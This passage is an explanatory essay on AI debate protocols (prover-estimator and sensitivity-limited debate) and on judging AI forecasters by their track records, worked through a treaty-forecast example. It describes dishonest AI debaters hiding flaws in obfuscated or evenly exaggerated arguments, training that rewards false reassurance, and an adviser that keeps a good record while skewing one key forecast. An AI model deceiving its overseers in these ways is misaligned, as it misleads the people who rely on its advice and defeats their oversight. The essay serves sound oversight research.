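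Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate a stable argument with an example similar to this one. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most studies do. To make the claim look false, an estimator has to say that at least 50 of the 200 favourable studies are flawed. If it doesn't say which ones, it has to give each a 50/200, or 25%, chance of being flawed. That is a large error, and an honest prover can exploit it by picking any sound study. The conclusion can be completely wrong only if the subclaims are off by a quarter, so ρ = 4.

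In a chain of eight true subclaims, an estimator can make the conclusion look false by lowering its probability for each one by only 1/8. A chain of n true subclaims has ρ = n, so here ρ = 8. If the estimator gives each of the eight subclaims 95%, the conclusion's probability of failing can be as high as 40% if the failures never overlap (the lower Fréchet bound), and is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, if they are independent.

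The 2025 version excluded such arguments completely. It required ρ to be below 1, so the error in the conclusion had to be smaller than the error in the subclaims. With ε = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, for example, shifting every subclaim by 0.05 could move the conclusion by at most 0.025. The eight-step chain moves by about 0.34, more than thirteen times the limit. The rewards were also much steeper. The reward ratio, which sets the weight of each round relative to the next, was

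r = ε(1 − ρ)/4

On the same figures, r is 0.00625, so each round counted 160 times as much as the one before.

The error in the 2025 theorem came from the definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim taken alone, which is also the probability passed to the next round. The two differ widely in the earlier example, where the eighth subclaim has a probability of 7/8 taken alone but 0 if the other seven are true. The corrected definition also allows ρ to be greater than 1, and the reward ratio is now 1/ρ.

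Under the corrected rules, an honest prover can defend a chain, but the protocol gains little from debating it. If the prover presents eight steps as a flat list, ρ is 8 and there is one split, so the prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/64. Grouping the steps in pairs raises that payoff to 1/16, because each split then has two subclaims, which makes ρ = 2, and three splits reach all eight steps. If η is the same fraction of the guaranteed payoff in both cases, the formula also gives an estimator size nearly two million times smaller for the paired steps.

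An eight-step chain would therefore be manageable if the judge could settle each step directly, but then the judge could check all eight without a debate. The steps of the treaty forecast are much larger. If each step holds only when 128 small judgements about documents, satellite images and people's motives are all right, the whole argument has 1,024 end claims. With ten rounds of splitting each claim in two, the honest prover is guaranteed a payoff of only 1/2,048. If the judge wrongly rejected one in a hundred true end claims, the prover would lose about 0.01 on average each time it told the judge that the estimator's figure for a true end claim was too low, which is about twenty times its guaranteed payoff.

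The difficulty is the same one the judge faced in the obfuscated physics debates. Suppose that the estimator gives every end claim a probability of 1,023/1,024, and that the prover always calls this too low. If the argument is honest, the prover gains 1/1,024 every time. If the argument is obfuscated, with one false end claim that nobody can find, the prover gains the same amount in 1,023 debates out of 1,024 and loses almost 1 in the other, so its average gain is zero. But it takes about a thousand debates to see the difference, roughly as many as it would take to check every end claim. A stable argument can need far fewer debates than it has end claims. If each claim splits into 300 subclaims at each of three levels and ρ = 4, there are 27 million end claims, but about 64 debates are enough to give a useful training signal.

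Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that a prover may know the right answer but have only unstable arguments for it. The protocol then treats the honest argument like a false one, because it has no efficient way to tell them apart. They describe this as erring on the side of safety. In the treaty debate, though, the rejected argument may be a true warning about B.

The definition also favours arguments that the risk is low, as a preference for robust arguments does. A prover that claims the risk is at least 27% has to defend a minimum probability for each of the eight steps. One that claims it is at most 20% may need only a single subclaim, such as that B's chance of obtaining unregistered chips is at most 20%. An argument with one subclaim has ρ = 1, the most favourable value in these examples. A prover that knows only that the total is too high, perhaps from a base rate, can't use this shortcut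 because it has no particular step to name.

One possible solution is to replace the chain with an argument that would still hold if several pieces of evidence were lost. The 2025 version included a theorem that enough independent evidence makes a stable argument possible, but the corrected version omits it.

### Barnes, Irving and Pfau on what the protocol solves

In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes called the technical work impressive but wrote that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate. Barnes also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected it to change in a new version. The corrected version has the same title, though its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

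Jacob Pfau, who had worked with Irving on the safety case for debate, asked Barnes to explain. One possibility was that Barnes already knew that obfuscation threatens only completeness, though the paper might still be important news to most other people. The other was that the proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists, which may be too weak to matter in practice. Barnes's main answer was that the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post by Barnes and Christiano. The problem there had always been telling a certain class of honest arguments from obfuscated ones, because a judge who rejects everything that might be obfuscated already has soundness.

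The dispute is partly about what counts as a solution. In the RSA-2048 debate, prover-estimator rules stop the dishonest side from gaining an advantage, because the estimator can express doubt about every range without finding a factor. This improves on rules under which the dishonest side usually wins. But Barnes and Christiano also wanted the judge to be able to accept the large honest arguments about icebergs and train tracks. Those arguments depended on many steps, and the new rules give an honest prover no efficient way to defend them in that form.

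When another reader asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes said that the definition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as conjunctive arguments, which need all their parts to be true, and proofs in which every step must be correct. Barnes was right about the 2025 definition. The 2026 correction allows such arguments at a higher ρ, but the resources required then grow with the number of steps, so Barnes's practical point still largely holds for long chains.

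Irving did not dispute that conjunctive arguments were excluded. He listed three requirements for an honest argument: it must be stable, it must be compact, and the prover must know the answers to its subclaims. Mathematicians can rewrite many problems so that the answer is spread over a huge number of related claims, which creates plenty of evidence and therefore stability. Under the third requirement, this rewriting doesn't help if no debater can work out whether those claims are true.

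Barnes thought debate might still work if obfuscated arguments are rare in practice. They may be hard to construct for most questions, or debaters may usually be able to find a compact, stable argument for what they know. Barnes saw clear counterexamples to the second possibility. For example, a system that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing translations may know what a sentence means but have no evidence it could show to a judge. But such cases might be relatively rare, and the honest debaters in the physics experiments may have used the wrong tactics. They could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence and less on long derivations.

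The other way would be a protocol that accounts for how the debaters understand the subject. Some large, unstable arguments follow the structure of the debaters' own knowledge, so if one branch contained a flaw, they would quickly recognise which. A mathematician, for example, may see almost at once that a proposed intermediate result is wrong. With other arguments, like the list of ranges without factors, the debaters have no such way to find a flaw. A protocol that distinguished these two kinds would let a judge trust more of the honest arguments, though it would still leave out knowledge that a system can't put into any argument humans understand.

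Irving agreed and said later experiments on debate had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau also thought researchers should find out how often stable arguments exist, and suggested testing debaters on whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear. Pfau did not know what independent evidence would look like for such a question. An adviser whose forecast depends on a sense of how B's leaders think would have much the same difficulty.

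## Rules that reject arguments too sensitive to a single step

Prover-estimator debate protects the judge only on average over many questions, and it needs an estimator that training may not find. Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun and Lijie Chen, who corrected its main theorem, then wrote *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* with Brown-Cohen, which describes a simpler protocol that removes both weaknesses. One debater lays out an argument and says which parts of it are true. The other either shows that the argument is too fragile to trust or picks one part to examine.

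### Alice's argument and Bob's two moves

The debaters are called Alice and Bob. Before they start, everyone agrees on a rule for combining subclaims, such as "the claim is true if most of these are", and on a limit ρ for how fragile an argument may be. Alice answers the question yes or no. Each round then has three steps:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into subclaims and says whether each one is true. Under the agreed rule, these answers must support what she said about the claim, or she loses.
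2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the result is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob draws one subclaim at random, using odds that come out of the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim directly, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her about it.

In this form of debate, Bob only has to understand how the subclaims fit together. Obfuscated arguments worked in the original form because he had to know which of Alice's answers was false.

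### Measuring fragility

Bob calculates a measure called fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues explain it using the social science claim that a certain statistical assumption is justified. The agreed rule is that the assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her. If she is wrong that a majority support her, at least 17 of those 66 must be bad. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding a bad one, or just over a quarter. The sensitivity is the inverse of that chance, slightly under 4.

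Suppose she says that only 50 of the 99 support her. A single bad paper among them would overturn the majority, and checking one of the 50 at random would find it one time in fifty. The sensitivity is 50, and Bob would have to check all 50 papers to be sure. If the rules cap sensitivity below 50, Bob can point this out and win at once, even if all 50 papers are sound.

Fractional block sensitivity can be defined for any rule. It is the smallest total weight that can be divided among the subclaims, with no negative weights, so that every set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. Bob picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its share of the total. If Alice's conclusion is false, her false answers form one of those sets, so Bob picks a false answer with a probability of at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. In the 66-paper case each supporting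 paper has a weight of 1/17, and in the 50-paper case each has a weight of 1.

The weights can differ. Suppose a claim about State B holds if a defector's account is genuine and at least two of four satellite images show construction, and Alice says all five pieces of evidence are good. One false account is enough to overturn the claim, but it takes three bad images. The best weights are therefore 1 for the account and 1/3 for each image, which add up to 7/3. Bob picks the account with probability 3/7 and each image with probability 1/7. If the account is false or at least three images are bad, he catches Alice with probability at least 3/7.

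Fractional block sensitivity comes from the study of how many inputs a computer must read to evaluate a yes-or-no function. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, explain that it equals, up to a constant factor, the function's randomized certificate complexity, which is roughly how much of an untrusted proof a checker must read when it can choose at random where to look. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show in their corrected paper that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

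### What the new rules guarantee

If Alice's claim is false and the argument is within the limit, Bob lands on another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round. Over d rounds, he catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching it in a single debate, and at least a 99% chance over 293 debates. If Alice split every claim into 99 subclaims, checking the whole tree would take about 970,000 judgements.

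An honest Alice who knows the answers and stays within the limit wins all of those debates, so if she loses even one, she lied. This guarantee holds for each question separately. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate has neither property.

The difference matters to A's leaders because they have one treaty to decide on. Repeated debates about the treaty would give them evidence about the answer itself, as well as about how their adviser was trained. Bob's part is also mechanical enough that the leaders could probably run it on software they trust, which would leave Alice no second AI system to collude with.

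All of this assumes that the judge is always right. If the judge is wrong about one claim in a hundred, an honest Alice loses about three of the 293 debates, so a single loss no longer proves that she is dishonest. The leaders would then have to compare loss rates, which would be about 1% for an honest Alice and at least 2.5% for a dishonest one.

The new protocol doesn't widen the range of questions that debate can settle. As in prover-estimator debate, Alice has to know the answers to her subclaims and find a sturdy enough decomposition.

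### Why a cleverer protocol would not help

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better without a further assumption. They consider a checker who sees the whole tree of subclaims, has help from an honest Bob, and can question Alice freely, so that only human judgement is limited. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who wants to be right 90% of the time must ask the human judge at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions.

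The proof uses the fact that every fragile argument has a set of end claims that the checker rarely asks about and that would overturn the conclusion if they were false. If two worlds differ only in whether those claims are true, a checker that asks m questions notices the difference with probability at most m/ρᵈ. Otherwise it gives the same verdict in both worlds, and that verdict is wrong in one of them.

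This bound applies to the tree Alice presents. If she has a sturdier argument for the same conclusion, the bound for that argument is lower.

The proof also treats human judgement as a black box that can be queried but not inspected, so the judge's view of one claim gives no information about its view of another. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies questions about more structured information, namely data encoded as a low-degree polynomial. Any database can be encoded this way. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a few points, so a system that lies about even one entry must defend a polynomial that is wrong almost everywhere, and the checker can expose it with a single query at a random point.

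Using the same method on people would require something like reading the code that implements their judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. A weaker kind of structure might be enough, and Chen and colleagues suggest studying black boxes whose answers a learning system could predict. A judge's opinions of fifty similar satellite images are surely related, so the black-box assumption is probably too pessimistic for some parts of the treaty forecast, but nobody has yet designed a protocol that uses such relationships.

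Research that drops the second debater has run into the same limit. Chen and colleagues have a single AI system prove its answer to a checker, provided the answer would stay the same if a small share ε of the human judgements behind it changed. The checker then needs only about 1/ε spot checks. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this more efficient by returning the system to a saved earlier state before each question, so that its answers can't depend on what the checker has already asked. In their experiment, the system took a majority vote over as many as 67 million small judgements about an image of a digit. The checker needed about 80 of them to reduce the chance of accepting a wrong result to about one in a trillion.

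A majority vote is close to the easiest case. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the checker could have estimated the result without an AI system by sampling about as many judgements itself. They also selected images for which at least an eighth of the judgements would have to change to alter the result. In a chain, changing one judgement is enough, so the checker would have to check every judgement instead of a sample.

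### Asserting a chain and denying one

None of these researchers discuss geopolitical forecasts, so applying their measure to the treaty question requires further reasoning. As before, each step becomes a claim that a probability is at least a certain value.

Suppose Alice says that B will gain a hidden lead. Her argument needs all eight of its steps, so its sensitivity is 8, the same as its ρ in prover-estimator debate. If each step rests on eight smaller claims, and each of those on eight more, the argument has 8³ = 512 end claims. If only one is false, Bob finds it in one debate out of 512.

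Repeating the debate 512 times catches the lie only 63% of the time, and reaching 99% takes about 2,360 debates. A judge who checked each end claim once would be certain to find the error. Smaller splits make no difference, because dividing the same argument in two at each level takes nine levels and still produces 2⁹, or 512, end claims. Barnes and Christiano's obfuscated tree would also pass a limit of 2 at each of its ten levels, and Bob would then need 1,024 debates on average to find the flaw, the same as if he were guessing.

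The protocol also does no better than prover-estimator debate when Alice slightly exaggerates every step, because the judge still has to tell a probability of 85% from one of 92%.

If Alice instead argues that B will *not* gain the lead, she only has to name one broken step, as in prover-estimator debate. She might say that B can't obtain unregistered chips. The sensitivity is then 1, however long the chain is, and Bob challenges that step. If it fails because of one broken part, and that part fails because of one missing component, he can reach the end claim that decides the matter in a single debate. With a limit of 4, the rules would reject the warning that B will gain the lead but allow the reassurance that it won't.

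But the advantage can switch sides. To show that B can't obtain chips, Alice has to show that every way of obtaining them is closed. If there are six ways, she is wrong if even one is open, so this part of her denial has a sensitivity of 6. Someone arguing that B can obtain chips has to show only that one way is open. The same applies to whole routes to a lead, because a denial has to rule out the three other routes as well as the secret data centre.

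The table gives the sensitivity at each level, assuming for simplicity that every route has eight steps and every step can succeed in six ways.

| Part of the question | Alice says B will succeed | Alice says B will fail |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of four routes works | 1 | 4 |
| All eight steps of a route hold | 8 | 1 |
| At least one of six ways to complete a step is open | 1 | 6 |
| All three levels multiplied together | 8 | 24 |

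With these invented figures, the reassurance is three times as fragile as the warning. The bias towards reassurance therefore comes largely from describing a danger as a single route with only one way to complete each step. The judge should ask what alternatives B has before accepting the rule that combines the steps.

### Whether to reject fragile arguments outright

Li and colleagues consider their limit natural. They write that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at every step yet is highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that because people make mistakes, a result that changes when a few of their answers change doesn't mean very much.

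Suspicion of such arguments is well founded when they have hundreds of fuzzy steps, but much less so when they have only a few. If a conclusion needs 512 judgements to be right and each is 99% reliable, with independent errors, the chance that all of them are right is 0.6%. Even a completely honest argument of this kind would almost certainly contain a mistake. With eight judgements, the chance that all are right is 92%, which is good enough for many decisions.

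Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. With three people per question, the 512 answers would all be right about 86% of the time, again if errors are independent. This reduces the effect of careless judging but doesn't make the chain less sensitive to a single step. A dishonest Alice still needs only one false step among eight, and Bob still has a one in eight chance of picking it. Making the argument less sensitive requires evidence about the conclusion as a whole, such as a dozen separate signs of a secret programme, several of which could be wrong without changing the verdict.

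The main objection to these rules is that many real dangers depend on a chain of steps. A surprise attack or a secret weapons programme succeeds only if every part of it does, so an honest warning about one may have to follow the same structure. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, accepts that most practical reasoning has at least one unstable point. A debater might begin by explaining what a question means and then offer plenty of evidence, all of it useless if the explanation was wrong.

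A single point like this adds only 1 to the sensitivity under the new measure, as the defector's account did when it raised the total from 4/3 to 7/3. The problem arises when an argument has many such points. UK AISI expects accidental mistakes at these points to do less harm than strategic ones, and asks researchers to prove that a weaker form of stability is enough to keep out intentional mistakes. A proof would especially help honest warnings, which would no longer have to meet a standard designed for dishonest debaters.

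Until then, a lot depends on how leaders interpret a loss for Alice. If Bob wins because her argument is too sensitive to a single step, he has shown only that she didn't offer a sturdy argument. His win doesn't show whether B will cheat, and leaders who took it as a "no" would be treating a lack of proof as reassurance.

The same confusion could distort training. Suppose B will cheat, but the only argument for this exceeds the limit. Alice loses every debate if she answers yes, but may win 63 out of 64 if she answers no with a false argument that stays within a limit of 4 for three rounds. A system rewarded for each debate separately would learn to give the false reassurance. Developers could instead reward Alice only for winning all of 293 debates, which she would do with the false answer at most 1% of the time. But the true answer would still earn no reward, so they would presumably also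 need to let Alice say that she can't prove either answer.

The limit is also adjustable. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between allowing sensitive arguments and limiting the computation needed to verify them. A developer who trains a system on millions of questions has to keep the limit low, but a government considering one treaty can set it much higher. If each of the 512 end claims takes an analyst half an hour, checking all of them takes 256 hours, which is less than a week's work for ten people. Rejecting a warning of that size because it is fragile would be a poor decision when the leaders could have it checked.

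Splitting each claim into eight for three more levels would bring the total to 262,144 end claims, which would take one analyst about 65 years to check. A's leaders could not verify that argument in time, and they shouldn't accept its conclusion on the basis of a debate. They could still use the argument as a list of things for their intelligence services to look for.

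## The view that forecasters should be judged by results

A's leaders could not check an argument with 262,144 end claims in time, but they could check how often their adviser has been right. They would ask it many questions whose answers are already known or soon will be, score its probabilities, and trust its forecast about the treaty as far as that record justifies. Only the adviser's probabilities would be scored, so it would have no incentive to hide a flaw in a long argument.

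### The records of human forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began scoring experts' political forecasts in the 1980s. His methods had their largest test from 2011 to 2015, in a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for events such as Serbia becoming an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Martin (2026) reports in *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* that the team was more accurate than professional analysts who had classified information.

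The project called its best forecasters superforecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which Mellers and colleagues measured how well people could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not. Superforecasters did this as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary participants did 60 days ahead.

This skill lasts. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between forecasters' accuracy in one season of the tournament and the next, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The accuracy measure also gave more credit to people who answered more questions, so some of this stability probably reflects steady participation.

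Government analysts can have track records too. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports in *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*. The analysts were good at separating what would happen from what would not, but they were underconfident. Their probabilities were closer to 50% than their knowledge justified, especially on hard questions and on those that mattered most for policy. Mandel and Barnes removed much of the error by moving the probabilities away from 50%.

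With a record like this, a reader can correct a forecaster's habitual error without finding its cause. Martin, for example, adjusts a crowd's combined forecast p with the formula

p^1.5 / (p^1.5 + (1 − p)^1.5)

This correction turns 27% into about 18% and leaves 50% unchanged. If the treaty adviser's forecasts on past questions needed the same correction, A's leaders could apply it without knowing which of the eight steps the adviser had overrated.

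### Judgement that nobody can write out

Scoring also tests knowledge that the adviser can't explain, which debate mostly misses. Barnes and Christiano suggested that to trust such knowledge, people may have to understand how the model generalises, meaning how well its performance on questions they can check carries over to questions they can't. For example, A's leaders could test the adviser's sense of B's willingness to cheat by asking it about a hundred other governments' decisions and counting how often it was right.

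Judging by results also avoids the bias against true warnings that depend on hundreds of small judgements. If an adviser with a good record gives such a warning a high probability, leaders have a reason to believe it.

Leaders who rely on an adviser's record have to assume that the treaty question is like the questions in the record. The most serious reason for doubt is that the adviser may have a motive to mislead them. An adviser that wanted A to sign could answer a thousand tournament questions accurately, lower one figure in its treaty forecast, and still have an excellent record. Debate is meant for this situation because it rewards an opponent for objecting to that figure. Leaders relying on a record would instead have to keep the adviser from knowing which questions matter, perhaps by mixing the treaty question with many invented ones, and a capable system might still recognise it.

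### How well AI systems forecast now

Metaculus, a forecasting site, regularly compares a team of the best AI forecasting systems (bots) with a team of ten professional human forecasters. The professionals' forecasts stay hidden so that the bots can't copy them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero would mean that the teams did equally well.

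| Round | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better. If the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. But individual professionals took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and bots together. Choosing the bots carefully also matters, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

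In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth in the open contest, which had hundreds of entrants. A year earlier, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In August, de Neufville (2026) judged in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they had come close. Governments have started to use such systems. One start-up, Mantic, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

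A third comparison, from ForecastBench, is more disputed. ForecastBench is an ongoing test with questions about data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction markets. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems.

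Good Judgment's reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that these people worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to their method. It adds that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given, so high scores may partly reflect copying. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the result, but both points are reasonable. The reply also claims that Metaculus's professionals lead by a large margin, which is no longer true after the two 2026 rounds.

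These results make it hard to argue that the best AI systems are much worse than the best people at ordinary forecasting questions. But ordinary questions are short. Typical ones in the spring round were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March.

### Testing a forecaster on the past

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so developers also test AI systems on past events and try to keep the systems from seeing later information. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this information often gets through.

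A system tested on past questions can sometimes infer the answer from the fact that the tester already knows it. In 2021, a forecaster might have been asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A system that knows it is being tested on this question in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been confirmed until she turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 10% of the questions in one published set were trivial for a similar reason. If those questions would otherwise have been of average difficulty, answering them perfectly would lower a system's average Brier score by a tenth without any forecasting skill.

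Search engines leak information too. A search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned articles about American politics, though the date only became politically famous after the events of January 2021. A model's stated training cutoff is also unreliable. One version of GPT-4o answered that it had no knowledge of events after October 2023, but gave the date of a November 2023 summit when its instructions listed November as its knowledge cutoff.

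A forecaster can also do well by gambling. Suppose every question in a test depends on one election, and each side has an even chance of winning. A cautious forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler picks a side and says 90% for everything that would follow from its victory. The gambler gets 0.01 if that side wins and 0.81 if it loses, an average of 0.41. The gambler is the worse forecaster but scores better half the time. If ten gamblers back each side, a gambler will always top the rankings. Geopolitical questions may be especially vulnerable to this, because one war can decide dozens of them. A's leaders should therefore want a record that covers several unrelated crises.

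### Checking forecasts against each other

Consistency checks test whether a forecaster's probabilities for related questions fit together, so they don't require known outcomes. Paleka and Sudhir describe a forecaster who gives both main American parties a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. They measure such errors by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Among the AI systems they tested, more consistent forecasters tended to get better Brier scores when the questions resolved. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models With Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4 sometimes predicted that a sports record would get worse, which is impossible.

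In the treaty example, A's leaders could put two questions to separate copies of the adviser:

- Will B run a secret programme that escapes the inspectors?
- Will B do this, also escape A's intelligence services, and gain a decisive lead?

Suppose the first copy's forecast is 38%, which matches the first six steps of the chain, and the second copy's is 45%. These can't both be right, since the second event can't happen without the first. A trader could buy a ticket for 38 cents that pays a dollar if the first event happens, and sell one for 45 cents that pays a dollar if the second happens. The trader keeps the 7-cent difference and can't lose, because the first ticket pays out whenever the second does.

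The leaders could use the same method against a debater who merges or splits steps. If the adviser gives 0.85 to each of steps five to seven, a copy that has not seen those figures should give about 0.61 (0.85³) to the single step "the programme stays hidden". An answer of 0.85 would show that the wording is changing the estimate. As with cross-examination in debate, the copies must not see each other's answers, or they could make their own answers match.

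However, consistency is much easier to achieve than accuracy. A dishonest debater who claims a probability of 0.917 for each of eight steps and 0.50 for the whole chain is consistent, because 0.917⁸ is 0.50. These checks therefore miss exaggeration that is spread evenly across the steps, which is the kind an opponent finds hardest to expose in a debate. Passing a check adds fairly little support for a forecast, although failing one is good evidence against it.

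### Whether exchanging reasons improves forecasts

A government that judges advisers by their records might still want them to discuss the treaty before advising on it. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this kind of discussion between AI models on 202 resolved yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. Groups of three models first made separate forecasts. Each model then read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, and gave a new probability. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and others contained three copies of one model. The models in a group had either the same background information or different pieces of it.

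The table gives the log loss of each group's median forecast. Log loss is the score under the logarithmic rule with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Different | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
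| Three copies of one model | Different | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Only the first result is statistically significant. It is equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for making four comparisons. A strict adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125, which the result just misses. They suggest that copies of one model share the same errors, so reading each other's reasons gives them nothing new. If this plausible explanation is right, two copies of the same system might be poor critics of each other's forecasts.

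The exchange was also cooperative. No model was defending an answer it believed was wrong, and no judge had to pick a winner, so the result doesn't show how well a forecast would hold up in a debate against a dishonest opponent.

Advisers should probably commit to their own figures before they confer. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) combined forecasts from four AI models with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models on 4,974 questions. The best single model's Brier score was about 25% worse than the existing forecasts', but adding the models still improved those forecasts by 3.35%. When the models saw the existing forecast first, the improvement they could offer fell by about half. A's leaders could therefore learn something from a second adviser with a worse record, as long as it had not already read the first adviser's answer.

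Karvetski and colleagues studied whether forecasters' written reasons can be used to predict their accuracy. They had an AI model score more than 55,000 explanations from the IARPA tournament for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using past data or oversimplifying, and combined the scores into one measure of quality. This measure had a correlation of 0.55 with a person's accuracy over a season, compared with 0.70 for the person's past accuracy. For a single forecast, the quality of the reasons was the better predictor, with a correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.13 for past accuracy.

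The second comparison weakens the case for relying on results alone, because A's leaders have only one forecast to judge. But both correlations are very low. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in accuracy, mostly because the accuracy of a single forecast depends so much on luck. The reasons were also more useful for spotting bad forecasts than for identifying the best ones. Fewer than 1% of the reasons built an estimate from parts, so the study can't show how to recognise a good chain of steps.

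On a smaller set of explanations, human readers' ratings had a correlation of 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the AI model's measure, although the two were about equal in a second dataset. The ratings were strongly correlated with length (0.62), which had almost no relationship with accuracy. A judge who also preferred longer explanations would be easy to mislead with an obfuscated argument. Even the AI model's measure might fail in a debate, because the people in the tournament were not writing to score well on it. A debater rewarded for showing the right patterns could learn to produce them without becoming a better forecaster.

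### From short questions to a five-year treaty

Forecasts in the Good Judgment Project's data looked 1 to 549 days ahead, according to Martin, so even the longest covered less than a third of the treaty's five years. Older long-range forecasts offer little help. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reviewed past exercises and found that many had stated their predictions too vaguely to score.

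The best evidence comes from Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They scored judgements that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about risks over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which states would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts reached further ahead on subjects where specialists had no short-term advantage.

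This is mildly encouraging, because a secret weapons programme is fairly close to the treaty case. A good short-term record in a subject may also suggest that longer forecasts in it deserve some trust. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance, and their forecasters were human. AI changes quickly, and forecasters have been unusually bad at predicting it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one. The eighth step of the treaty forecast, turning secret work into a decisive lead, depends on AI progress.

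The treaty question is also conditional on A's signature. Astral Codex Ten describes a Forecasting Research Institute test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but think the systems are still behind superforecasters on conditional questions.

Even an accurate conditional forecast may not tell the leaders what signing would change. Suppose that relations with B are equally likely to be good or bad, and that A signs 80% of the time if they are good and 20% if they are bad. The risk of a hidden lead is:

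| Relations with B | A signs | A does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 25% |
| Bad | 40% | 45% |

Signing lowers the risk by 5 points whether relations are good or bad. But relations are good in four-fifths of the cases with a signature and only one-fifth of the cases without one. The correct forecast is therefore 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24% with a signature and 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 45% = 41% without. A forecaster with a perfect record on conditional questions would report a difference of 17 points, more than three times the real effect.

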